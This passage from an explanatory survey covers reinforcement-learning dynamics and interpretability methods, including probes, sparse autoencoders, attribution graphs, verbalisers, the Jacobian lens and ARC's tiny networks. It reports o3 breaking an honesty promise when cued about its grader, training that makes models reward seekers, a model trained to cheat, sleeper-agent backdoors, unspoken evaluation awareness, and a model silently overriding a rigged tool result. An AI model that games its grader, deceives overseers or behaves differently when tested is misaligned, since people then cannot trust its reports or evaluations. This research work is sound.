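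Højmark and colleagues changed what the model had learned about its grader by fine-tuning it on fictional documents. A language model wrote thousands of these, including memos, news articles and academic papers. In one set, the grader prefers Python code that builds lists with a compact expression called a comprehension, while users prefer ordinary loops. A second set reverses the two preferences. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of the model on each set, using about 20 million tokens per copy, and gave both copies the same programming tasks. If the copy trained to expect a grader who prefers comprehensions uses them more often than the other copy does, the model is following the grader more than the users.

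The researchers avoided putting the preferences in the prompt, because the model might have disbelieved them or recognised the test. They also avoided documents describing AI models following the preferences, because the model might simply have imitated them.

To compare the two copies, they calculated a gap:

gap = logit(R₁) − logit(R₂)

R₁ is how often the model uses comprehensions when the grader, but not users, is said to prefer them, and R₂ is how often it uses them when the preferences are reversed. The logit of a rate R is the natural logarithm of R/(1 − R). The logit scale keeps differences visible when a rate is close to 0 or 100%. A positive gap means the model follows the grader's stated preference.

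The team first tested the method on three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, after training one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. An early version of the method used documents that described only one party's preferences, and it could not tell the copies apart. For example, the model trained to please the leadership read that EU law required Python comprehensions and reasoned that the leadership must want them too. When the documents gave two parties conflicting preferences, the method identified the right party for each copy on short Python tasks.

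The researchers then applied it to several versions of o3, saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one test, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest but could complete its task only by breaking the promise. The rates at which it broke the promise were as follows, with the gaps calculated from the rounded rates:

| Version of o3 | Grader said to reward completing the task | Grader said to reward honesty | Gap |
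|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late version was already breaking the promise at a rate close to 87% before it read the documents, so that figure doesn't show that they taught it to be dishonest. The 9% suggests that the late version's honesty depended heavily on what it had learned about the grader. Both sets of documents reduced dishonesty in the early version, perhaps because they all drew attention to keeping promises.

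Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the tendency to follow the grader's preferences over those of users or leadership also rose during training, though by varying amounts. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and leadership, the gap changed comparatively little, which makes it less likely that the later versions were simply more easily influenced by documents. In a separate experiment, training gpt-oss-120b to cheat increased the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

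These results are good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more sensitive to its grader, but not that it always will. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried a similar experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This was a small course project, and Olmo's training may have differed from o3's in many ways. Still, a developer could not assume that the o3 result applies to another model.

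### How a reward can strengthen a trait that it never mentions

The o3 experiments leave open why training should strengthen a trait that nobody asked for. Part of the answer is a piece of mathematics from evolutionary biology. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, showed that the average level of any trait changes during training according to the Price equation:

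ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω Δs]

Here s is a score for how strongly an answer shows the trait, and T is the average of s over the model's answers. The quantity ω is the factor by which a training step multiplies an answer's probability, so an answer that becomes 10% more likely has an ω of 1.1. The covariance is positive if answers with the trait tend to become more likely. The last term covers changes in the score of the same answer, which could occur if the trait were a pattern of activations. It is zero for traits visible in the answer itself.

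Suppose a model does sums and users offer hints. The model relies on the hint half the time and does its own calculation the other half. The hints are right 80% of the time and its own calculations 40%. The reward depends only on whether the answer is right, and one training step makes every right answer 10% more likely.

| Kind of answer | Before | ω | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on the hint, right | 40% | 1.10 | 44% |
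| Relies on the hint, wrong | 10% | 0.85 | 8.5% |
| Own calculation, right | 20% | 1.10 | 22% |
| Own calculation, wrong | 30% | 0.85 | 25.5% |

The share of answers that rely on the hint rises from 50% to 52.5%, and the covariance equals this increase, 0.025. If the hints were right only 20% of the time, the share would fall to about 49.3%. The reward function is the same in both cases and has no term for hints.

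Soubki and colleagues ran a similar experiment on a language model with half a billion parameters. They rewarded it for correct answers to multiple-choice arithmetic questions. The questions came with hints that were correct 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90% of the time, depending on the run. A control run had no hints. They measured how much an incorrect hint could change the model's answers to 512 test questions. Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time followed almost every incorrect hint. The change calculated from the Price equation closely matched the measured change.

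That match shows that a developer can estimate the equation's terms well from a sample of answers, which would be useful for monitoring a run. The equation itself did not need confirming, because it is true by definition as long as the training step does not create answers that were previously impossible. Calculating ω also required the model from both before and after the training step, so the equation accounts for a change that has already happened. To forecast a change, a developer would also need to know how training will alter ω.

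*Physics of RL* offers a toy model of reward-seeking to fill this gap. Let p be the probability that a model reasons about its reward, S its average score when it does, and L its average score when it does not. The overall average is pS + (1 − p)L. If training follows the slope of this average, each step changes the log-odds of p in proportion to p(1 − p)(S − L).

If S is 0.6, L is 0.4 and p is 0.001, this product is about 0.0002. At p = 0.5 it is 0.05, or 250 times as large. A rare habit of reasoning about reward therefore grows very slowly at first, even though it helps. In the meantime, the model may learn ordinary skills that raise L until reasoning about reward no longer gives an advantage.

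The outcome changes if the model trains on many kinds of task. Reasoning about reward might help with all of them, so learning it on one task would strengthen the habit on others, whereas the model has to learn ordinary skills separately for each. Under these assumptions, the model ends up seeking reward if the training is varied enough, and the rarer the habit is at the start, the more variety this takes. *Physics of RL* presents this as a hypothesis and warns readers not to take the details too seriously. Among other simplifications, the toy model sorts every attempt into one of two kinds and assumes that effects from different tasks add up.

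In December 2026, Apollo Research published *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. In it, the group introduced Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which pressures in training make a trait more common, and verified it on several reinforcement learning set-ups. The group wrote that discussion of how traits spread still relies mostly on qualitative arguments, and that measurements would give people a shared basis for testing those arguments.

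The toy model's hypothesis about variety matters because developers generally want varied training, which makes a model more widely useful. It could explain why o3 and Olmo 3 gave different results if o3's training was more varied, but nobody has shown that it was. A frontier developer could test the hypothesis more directly by recording a forecast for some trait before a large run, as Marin did for loss.

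### What theory allows and what training does

Mathematical results about training often show what could happen, and researchers then need experiments to find out when it does. For example, Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, studied language drift, in which a model's chain of thought fills up with strange or apparently meaningless language. Koller proved that fine-tuning on examples limits this drift and that reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers does not. This is because fine-tuning penalises a model for departing from the written examples, whereas a reward for the final answer is the same whatever the reasoning looks like.

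The proof does not imply that every such model will drift. In Koller's experiments, drift arose when the model had to learn a new kind of reasoning, but not when the original model could already produce the desired behaviour. This gives developers some idea of when to expect drift. He also proved that limiting drift limits the reward the model can expect to earn, so keeping the reasoning readable may reduce performance.

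Researchers have much less theory to start from when they study the goals a model acquires. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on one or more tasks in sequence, using more than 100 training histories, and observed them in over 250 unfamiliar environments. They ran this study because "we currently lack a principled understanding" of how an agent's training history determines what it will do in a new environment.

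## Methods for reading a model's internals, and what they have found

When researchers can't tell from a model's training what it has learned, they can look inside the finished model. Every method for doing this makes the model's activations readable by leaving something out, which limits what researchers can conclude.

### Probes and interventions

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property from a model's activations. Suppose researchers want to know whether a model represents the mood of a film review. They run it on reviews that people have labelled positive or negative, record the activations at one layer, and train the probe to predict the labels. A linear probe, the simplest kind, calculates

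ŷ = g(Wh + b)

Here h is the vector of activations, W and b are numbers learned from the labelled examples, and g converts the result into a prediction. If the probe is accurate on new reviews, the activations contain information about mood.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that a model may not use the information a probe finds. The nine-parameter network described earlier, which detects whether exactly one input is on, is an example. A probe on the neuron Sum could detect perfectly whether both inputs are on, because Sum's activation is 2 only in that case. But the network relies on a different neuron, Both, to bring the answer down to 0 in that case. If someone sets Both to 0 when the inputs are 1 and 1, the answer becomes 2.

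In a large model, researchers can use a similar intervention to remove whatever a probe has found:

h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

The probe's learned weights give its direction, w. If h is (3, 1) and w is (1, 1), then h·w is 4 and ‖w‖² is 2, so the researchers subtract (4/2)w = 2w from h, which leaves (1, −1). After the subtraction, the probe gives the same result for every input. If the model gets worse at a task, it was probably using the information for that task. If its performance doesn't change, the model may have a second copy of the information elsewhere.

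Researchers can also copy this information from one run of the model to another, a method called activation patching. They record the activation's component along w while the model reads a positive review, then insert it while the model reads a negative one. If the output becomes more positive, the model uses the information the probe detected.

Detecting a problem may not require an intervention. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 study of "sleeper agents", models deliberately trained to behave well until a trigger, such as the year 2024, appears in the prompt. The researchers asked the model whether it was doing something dangerous, and used the difference between its average activations after "yes" and after "no" as a probe. This probe ranked a triggered prompt above a normal one more than 99% of the time, although they had built it without examples of the trigger or the bad behaviour.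 The planted fault changed the activations unusually strongly, so many other probes would have worked too. A fault that arises by accident may be harder to detect.

### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can only find a property that someone has thought to label, whereas sparse autoencoders need no labels. Researchers use them to look for features rather than neurons because a model may represent more concepts than it has neurons.

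A sparse autoencoder has two parts. The encoder takes the activations from one place in the model and calculates a much longer list of numbers, one for each feature, most of which are zero. The decoder has a fixed direction for each feature. It multiplies each direction by that feature's number and adds up the results to rebuild the original activations. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original activations h and the rebuilt activations ĥ. The second is the sparsity penalty, the sum of the feature activations z multiplied by λ, a number the researchers choose.

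Suppose the activations are (3, 4), λ is 0.1, and the decoder has three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8).

| Features used | Rebuilt activations | Error | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of the first and 4 of the second | (3, 4) | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 5 of the third | (3, 4) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4.95 of the third | (2.97, 3.96) | 0.0025 | 0.495 | 0.4975 |

The penalty favours describing the activations with one feature instead of two. It also means that training can lower the total a little further by making the feature weaker than it should be, as the last row shows. Some newer versions avoid this by keeping only the strongest features, commonly between 32 and 150, and setting the rest to zero.

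The features come without names, so researchers or another language model label each one by reading the passages that activate it most strongly and guessing what those passages have in common. The OpenAI team identified the "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o this way.

A sparse autoencoder's features do not account for all of a model's activations, and the part they miss is called the reconstruction error. The features' labels can also mislead. In a fault called absorption, a general feature stays inactive on some examples because a more specific one activates instead, so a feature labelled "animals" might fail to respond to dogs. And each sparse autoencoder describes only one location in the model, so it can't show how the features at one layer produce those at the next.

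### Attribution graphs

In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published a method for tracing these connections. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic then offered to customers.

The researchers first trained a set of features to replace the model's neurons. These features predict the neurons' output from their input, whereas a sparse autoencoder rebuilds the activations it receives. Each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones. The set for Haiku had 30 million features. The model with these features in place of its neurons is called a replacement model.

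A replacement model only approximates the original model. Ameisen and colleagues tested one for a small 18-layer research model, using prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence. The two models chose the same next token on 50% of these prompts.

To study a particular prompt, the researchers therefore add error terms. If the neurons' output is 10 and the features' is 7, the error term is 3. The researchers also copy the original model's attention. The corrected replacement gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. The error terms guarantee this match, so it is not evidence that the two work in the same way.

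Next, the researchers calculate how much each feature contributes to each later one. The contribution is the first feature's activation multiplied by the strength of the connection, so an activation of 2 and a strength of 1.5 give a contribution of 3. These contributions form the attribution graph. It can have millions of connections, so a program removes the least important parts. With the usual settings, this leaves a tenth of the features and other nodes and reduces the behaviour the graph explains by 20%. The researchers then group what remains by hand.

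For example, Haiku correctly completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph had a path from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin, alongside a shortcut that skipped Texas. To check the longer path, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated the California ones. The model then answered "Sacramento".

The graphs have large gaps. Nobody can interpret the error terms, and the graphs show what information attention moved between tokens but not why. Anthropic has since extended the method to cover some of this. Lindsey and colleagues estimated that they got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published cases where the method had worked, and wrote that even these captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

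### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

In the most complete example, Haiku was given the prompt "calc: 36+59=" and answered 95. To find out what each feature did, the researchers gave the model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted the feature's activation at the equals sign. A feature for sums of roughly 92 appears as a diagonal band, and a feature for adding a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 appears as a regular grid.

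The graph for 36 + 59 had two main routes and a third of intermediate precision. One main route estimated the size of the answer. Features for numbers near 36 and numbers near 60 together activated a feature for sums near 92. The other worked out the last digit, using features that act like entries in a memorised addition table. The entry for 6 and 9 activated a feature for sums ending in 5. Neither route is enough by itself, but together they give 95, the only number between 87 and 97 that ends in 5.

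There is a mathematical reason for the entries in the table. Before a feature applies its threshold, its input f is a contribution from the first number plus a contribution from the second, plus a constant. It follows that

f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4)

because both sides contain the same contributions. A feature that is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 has a positive total on the left, so at least one term on the right must be positive too. The feature would then also be active for a sum of 4 or 6. No feature can therefore detect "the sum is 5" in one step, and the model needs something in between. For the same reason, no single neuron could do the job of Jurafsky and Martin's small network.

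Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph by reversing the sign of one group of features at a time in the original model:

| Features reversed | Result |
|---|---|
| First number ends in 6 | The model answers 98 |
| Second number ends in 9 | The model answers 91 |
| Table entry for 6 and 9 | Probability spreads over a range of about 5 |
| Approximate size of either number | The estimate weakens, and the last-digit route is unaffected |

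These results are good evidence that the two routes are separate, but they don't show that anyone can predict the model's mistakes exactly. The answer 98 looks as if the model had added 9 to 9 instead of 6 to 9. If so, reversing the 9 should have made it add 6 to 6 and answer 92, but it answered 91.

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku, in an ordinary conversation, how it had got the answer. It described the method taught in schools: add the ones, carry the 1, then add the tens. The graph for this conversation contained the same features as the graph for the bare sum. The researchers attribute the mismatch to the model having learned to add and to explain addition in separate ways. Training shaped how it adds by rewarding correct predictions, while its explanation imitates those that people have written. This example shows that developers can't always find out how a model works by asking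 it, though it doesn't show that models' accounts of themselves are always wrong.

The table entry for 6 and 9 was also active in text without a plus sign. One example was a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year. The journal's volumes began in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers swapped in the entry for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998. This is stronger evidence than another sum would have been, because the explanation correctly predicted the result in a very different kind of text. It remains unclear how the model recognises that a citation calls for addition. The plots cover 10,000 sums, but the interventions in the table cover only one sum on one model.

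### Planning a rhyme

Haiku appears to plan rhymes in advance, even though it produces one token at a time. When Lindsey and colleagues gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. The "rabbit" features also made the word "like" more probable, which suggests that the model was preparing a sentence that could end in "rabbit".

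The researchers then activated features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems. The model ended its line with the chosen word in 70% of cases, usually after changing the rest of the line to fit. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. Either the model does not always plan, or the 30 million features did not include ones for some of the words it had planned.

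### Putting activations into words

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) acknowledges that the output of sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs is still complex, and announces a method that produces ordinary English instead. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how the method works.

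The method uses two copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives a prompt asking for a description, with the activations inserted in place of one of the prompt's tokens, and writes up to about 500 tokens. The second, the reconstructor, reads only this description and tries to rebuild the activations. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbaliser when the rebuilt activations are close to the originals. The researchers hope that an informative description will make the activations easier to rebuild.

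This reward does not require the description to be true, or even readable. In some early runs, the verbaliser produced garbled text that the reconstructor could still use. The team therefore asked Claude Opus 4.5 to imagine what a model reading the text would be "thinking about", and first trained both copies on the summaries it wrote. This kept the descriptions readable, but they may resemble thoughts partly because those summaries did. The team acknowledges that the summaries introduced unknown biases.

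To measure what was lost, the team compared the squared error of the rebuilt activations with the error from always guessing the average. The finished systems explained between 60% and 80% of the variance. The team trained them for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and did most of its case studies on Opus 4.6.

The descriptions contain many false statements about the text the model was reading. When the model read a passage on Korean history, one description named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Statements about general themes were right more often than statements about specific details, and those that recurred at several tokens were more likely to be true. Additional training barely changed the rate of false statements.

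Statements about what the model is "thinking" are harder to check, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for separate evidence in each case. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In five such conversations, the descriptions mentioned the other language long before the model used it, as if the model had concluded that the user was a foreign speaker. The descriptions led the team to suspect faulty training data, which it confirmed by finding examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

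In another case, Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool, and an attribution graph supported this.

The team also edited descriptions and used the reconstructor to turn the edits into changes in the activations. When it replaced the rabbit with a mouse in the description for the carrot poem, the model rhymed with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. In a second test, the prompt asked for an odd number but contained a formula rewarding even ones. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. When the team changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, odd numbers became much more common. This result is more convincing than the mouse result because the edit did not contain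 the answer. But the original behaviour was fragile, and the team could not reproduce it reliably in the version of the model that customers use.

The largest check was for evaluation awareness. The team sampled 50 tokens from each of the model's responses and counted the response as aware if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. More than 5% of responses counted as aware on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never wrote that it suspected a test. The measure also flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of which were conversations about designing evaluations.

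The measure also rose when researchers strengthened the model's internal representation of being tested, and fell when they weakened it. When they rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic, the measure fell or stayed the same on every one, although some of the differences were small enough to be noise. These results make the measure useful for comparing tests, but they don't show how strongly the model suspects a given test. The measure also missed some suspicion that the model had stated openly.

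The verbaliser is itself a language model, so it might work out what the original text was and guess how a model would interpret it. Barez and colleagues report that related systems, trained to answer questions about activations, often take similar shortcuts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recognise this risk and recommend using the descriptions to form hypotheses, then testing these in other ways. The method also takes a lot of computation. Each token needs a description of about 500 tokens, so describing every token is impractical for texts longer than about 10,000 tokens.

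### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al.) introduced a method for finding concepts that a model is in a position to mention, whether or not it does so. The method outputs a ranked list of words.

A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a calculation changes when someone slightly changes each input. For each layer ℓ, the researchers calculated

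J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

The fraction is how much a small change in the activations at token t changes the final layer's activations at the same or a later token, t′. E is the average over tokens and 1,000 prompts. If a change makes "spider" more likely in one text but not in most others, its average effect is small. To read a new set of activations, the researchers multiply them by J_ℓ and apply the model's usual last step, which gives each word a score.

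For example, when the model reads "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", "spider" appears on the list at the middle layers, though the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the direction for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6.

The lens leaves out a great deal. It has directions only for words that are single tokens, it treats the effects of small changes as if they added up, and its output is mostly unreadable in the first third of the layers. At any moment, about 25 of its directions are active above the level of chance. The part of the activations that these directions can describe, which the researchers call the J-space, never accounted for more than 10% of the variance.

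### Evidence for a workspace

According to a well-known theory of the human brain, most mental processing is unconscious, and information becomes conscious when it enters a "global workspace" that many specialised processes can use. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the J-space has a similar function in Claude, but they take no position on whether Claude has experiences. Their evidence comes mainly from swaps like the one between "spider" and "ant". A swap counted as a success only if the expected new answer became the model's first choice.

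| Swap | Model | Trials | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unspoken middle step of a question | Haiku 4.5 | 50 | 54% |
| The same | Sonnet 4.5 | 50 | 70% |
| The same | Opus 4.5 | 50 | 70% |
| Only the J-space part of the middle step | Sonnet 4.5 | 90 | 61% |
| Only the part outside the J-space | Sonnet 4.5 | 90 | 28% |
| The part outside, with the J-space held fixed | Sonnet 4.5 | 90 | 6% |

The direction for "spider" might already contain some of the answer "8", in which case the swap would be weak evidence about how the model reasons. To check, the researchers also swapped the answers. Swaps of the middle step took effect earlier in the network than swaps of the answer, by about 17% of the network's depth, so the model seems to use the middle step before it has worked out the answer.

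Comparing the J-space part with the rest gives the best evidence that the J-space matters more than its size suggests. For the 90 questions, the researchers represented each middle step with a probe made from average activations, without using the lens. The J-space accounted for only about 10–15% of the variance in these probes, but swapping that part worked more than twice as often as swapping the rest. Swapping the rest had hardly any effect when the researchers prevented it from affecting the J-space.

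A workspace should also make the same information available for different purposes. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives an example in which replacing France with China changed the model's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency. Of 192 such trials with countries, months, animals and number words, 76 succeeded, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. Countries worked best and number words worked poorly. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or the lens may have the wrong directions for them.

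Some tasks did not depend on the J-space. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 eight passages and swapped the passage's language for another in the J-space. After a swap from Spanish to French, the model identified a Spanish passage as French and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as an author who wrote in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

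The researchers then removed the ten strongest J-space directions at every token and tested the model on 14 kinds of task. Even the heaviest version of this removal hardly affected the model's performance on multiple-choice questions or its ability to judge the mood of a text. Accuracy on questions with an unspoken middle step fell almost to zero, and summaries and translations became worse than those of the smaller Haiku 4.5. Performance on mathematics problems fell much less when the model could write out its working, perhaps because it no longer had to keep intermediate results in the J-space.

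Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory of the workspace in the brain, assessed the evidence in a commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* They found many similarities between Claude and the brain, but wrote that the study had not fully established one important feature of the human workspace, which is that information near the threshold of awareness tends to enter it completely or not at all.

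Gurnee and colleagues added an experiment on this after the first draft of the commentary. They blended the input vectors for two countries in varying proportions, using 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences. In the early layers, the activations changed gradually with the blend. From about 38% of the way through the network onward, the activations switched sharply from one country to the other as the proportions changed. They measured this without the lens, so the lens cannot have created the effect.

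Dehaene and Naccache also questioned the figure of 25 active concepts, since people can usually hold only three or four things in mind. The lens counts words, but several words may describe the same idea. Later analyses suggested about six distinct ideas in total, with one or two at each layer. Loops between brain regions sustain the contents of the human workspace, whereas a transformer passes through its layers once for each token. Its successive layers and the text it has already written may partly make up for the lack of such loops.

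The commentary is not fully independent. Anthropic invited it, and Dehaene and Naccache wrote it during several rounds of discussion with one of the researchers. Anthropic ran all the experiments described here on its own models. It has released code and a demonstration for models with public parameters, so outsiders can test whether those models have a similar workspace, but they cannot repeat the interventions on Claude.

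## Measuring how much of a model's internals has been explained

Estimates of how much of a language model's internals people understand vary widely. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata estimated that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open model have a single main job that a person can describe. Jacob Hilton, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), put the share of the best models' internals that anyone understands at under 0.01%, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review report.

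Cammarata, who works at the interpretability start-up Goodfire, counted the parts of a network that a person can describe, while Hilton's group at ARC asks whether someone can use an explanation of the parts to work out how well the whole network performs. So far, the group has managed this only for tiny networks.

### A network with ten parameters

*AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) introduced a collection of models with 8 to 1,408 parameters. ARC trained them on simple tasks and released them as a challenge to anyone who hopes to understand large models completely. The networks ARC has studied longest were trained to find the position of the second-largest number in a list. For the list 3, 9, 7, the answer is the third position.

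Each of these networks has d neurons and reads a list of n numbers one at a time. At each step, a neuron's new activation depends on the number just read and on all the neurons' previous activations. After the last number, the network calculates a score for each position and picks the highest. This takes d parameters for reading a number, d² for connecting the neurons to one another and nd for calculating the scores:

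parameters = d + d² + nd

Two neurons and two numbers give 2 + 4 + 4 = 10 parameters. Four neurons and three numbers give 32, and 16 neurons and ten numbers give 432.

ARC built a perfect ten-parameter network by hand. If its neurons are A and B, which both start at 0, and the number just read is x, the rules are:

new A = x − A + B

new B = −x + A − B

Negative results become zero. The scores are A − B for the first position and B − A for the second. If the list is 3, 5, the first step gives A = 3 and B = 0. The second step gives A = 5 − 3 = 2 and B = 0, because −5 + 3 is negative. The scores are 2 and −2, so the network correctly picks the first position.

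We can also see why it always works. After the first step, A − B equals the first number, whether positive or negative. The second step subtracts the first number from the second number, so A ends up active if the second is larger, and B ends up active if the first is larger.

The network that ARC trained is less tidy and gets about one list in 13,000 wrong. For a list x, y, the difference between the network's two scores is ax − by, where a and b are positive and depend on which neurons are active, giving six cases. In four of them, the network is right as long as the correct coefficient is the larger one. In the other two, a and b need to be equal, and training made them equal to within about one part in 2,048. The network can therefore go wrong only when x and y are almost equal. ARC calculated an error rate of about one list in 2π × 2,048, or roughly 13,000, which is very close to the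 measured rate.

### How ARC scores an explanation

ARC uses the term "mechanistic estimate" for a calculation like this, which derives the network's accuracy from its parameters without running the network on examples. Some mechanistic estimates are poor. For instance, if a network has to choose between ten positions, someone could estimate its accuracy at 10% before doing any analysis.

One way to judge an estimate is to compare it with sampling, which means running the network on random lists and counting the mistakes. A good estimate should be at least as accurate as sampling with the same amount of computation. The estimate for the ten-parameter network easily meets this standard, since it took a handful of operations and sampling would have needed tens of thousands of lists to match it. Sampling is hard to beat on larger networks. If a network is right 95.3% of the time, 1,000 random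 lists will typically measure its accuracy to within 0.7 percentage points, and 100,000 lists to within 0.07.

ARC's stricter method is surprise accounting, which measures coincidences in bits. An event with a probability of one in two has a surprise of 1 bit, and an event with a probability of one in 2,048 has 11 bits. Someone who thought that the ten-parameter network was guessing would find 100 correct answers in a row surprising by 100 bits. An explanation should make the answers less surprising, but it also has to count the surprise of every fact it relies on. In ARC's *AlgZoo*, the explanation of the trained network comes to about 40 bits:

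| Fact that ARC checked | Bits |
|---|---|
| Signs of the ten parameters | 10 |
| Whether each of the four connections between neurons is stronger than 1 | 4 |
| Which of a and b is larger, in four cases | 4 |
| That a and b are nearly equal, in two cases | 22 |

ARC compares this total with the number of bits of optimisation that training used to select the network. Training has to produce the coincidences that make a network accurate, so if an explanation contains more coincidences than training could have produced, it has probably missed a further reason that connects them. ARC did not measure the amount of optimisation exactly, but it thinks 40 bits plausibly matches what training did here, so it is fairly comfortable calling this a full understanding.

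In practice, a developer would want to explain something like the absence of a harmful behaviour without being certain that it is absent. *Formal verification heuristic explanations and surprise* sets out ARC's method, and a reader discussing it suggested starting from the fact that a model had behaved well on a million random inputs. The developer would look for a low-surprise explanation of that fact, then try to extend it to all inputs.

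### From 32 parameters to 432

The largest network that ARC says it "more-or-less" fully understands has 32 parameters and is 98.5% accurate. Checking every case separately would have produced too much surprise, so the researchers used approximate symmetries in the network to handle several cases together. Their estimate roughly matched sampling. They also learned enough to build a version by hand that is 99.99% accurate.

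The 432-parameter network is 95.3% accurate, and ARC has not been able to explain it fully. Each neuron can be on or off at each step, which gives 160 on-or-off states for a list of ten numbers, compared with four in the ten-parameter network. The number of cases grows exponentially with the number of steps. If each parameter takes up 32 bits, the whole network takes up 13,824 bits, and training cannot have used more bits of optimisation than that. An explanation that needed more than 13,824 one-bit checks would therefore fail automatically.

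The researchers instead looked for neurons whose function they could describe, and found five. One holds roughly the largest number so far, excluding the latest. Another holds the amount by which the latest number raised the maximum. If the list begins 3, 9, the first neuron holds 3 and the second holds 6. Two of the other three use the maximum of the list with one number left out. This is useful because when the number left out is the largest, the maximum of the rest is the second largest. ARC extended the idea to build a 22-neuron network by hand that is 99% accurate.

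However, ARC's researchers could not turn these descriptions into an adequate estimate of the trained network's accuracy. Most of the other 11 neurons have many strong connections, and the researchers could not match them to neurons in the handmade version. The descriptions were also approximate, and the researchers had not worked out how much the errors mattered. ARC wrote that it would consider it a major breakthrough to match sampling on this network. In his August talk *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, Hilton (2026) still called such models "remarkably challenging to fully interpret".

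By its own standard, ARC has not explained the network at all well, though it has described five of the 16 neurons, which could be counted as explaining 31% of the network. ARC's standard is stricter than many purposes require. A researcher who wants to know why a model gave one particular answer doesn't need to calculate its overall accuracy. But language models can easily do the tasks in AlgZoo, so anyone who hopes to understand a language model completely should first be able to explain these networks.

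### Why many researchers gave up on neurons

Cammarata's estimate belongs to an older debate about whether researchers can understand networks one neuron at a time. A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several things that seem unrelated. A famous example, in the early image-recognition network InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own pattern of activation across the neurons. Suppose two neurons represent three features, with directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). A later part of the network measures each feature by multiplying each neuron's activation by the matching number in the feature's direction, adding the results and treating a negative total as zero. If only the second feature is present, the activations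 are (−0.5, 0.87). The total is 1 for the second feature and −0.5 for the other two, which counts as zero, so the network measures all three correctly.

If the second and third features are both present, the activations add up to (−1, 0), and each of the two features has a total of only 0.5. Superposition therefore works best for features that rarely occur together. It also makes single neurons hard to interpret. The first neuron in this example responds to all three features. Many researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because of this difficulty.

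*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that a polysemantic neuron does not prove superposition. For example, two neurons could represent just two features, with directions (1, 1) and (1, −1). Each neuron would respond to both features, but there would be no more features than neurons and the features would not interfere with each other.

Earlier evidence from language models was mixed. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* looked for more than 100 features in seven models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. The early layers appeared to use superposition, while some neurons in the middle layers seemed dedicated to particular features. *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) suggests that superposition may be common in the vectors passed between layers but not in the neurons themselves, partly because using it everywhere would create too much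 interference. If so, researchers could describe neurons individually but would still have trouble working out what information passes between them.

### Cammarata's case for neurons

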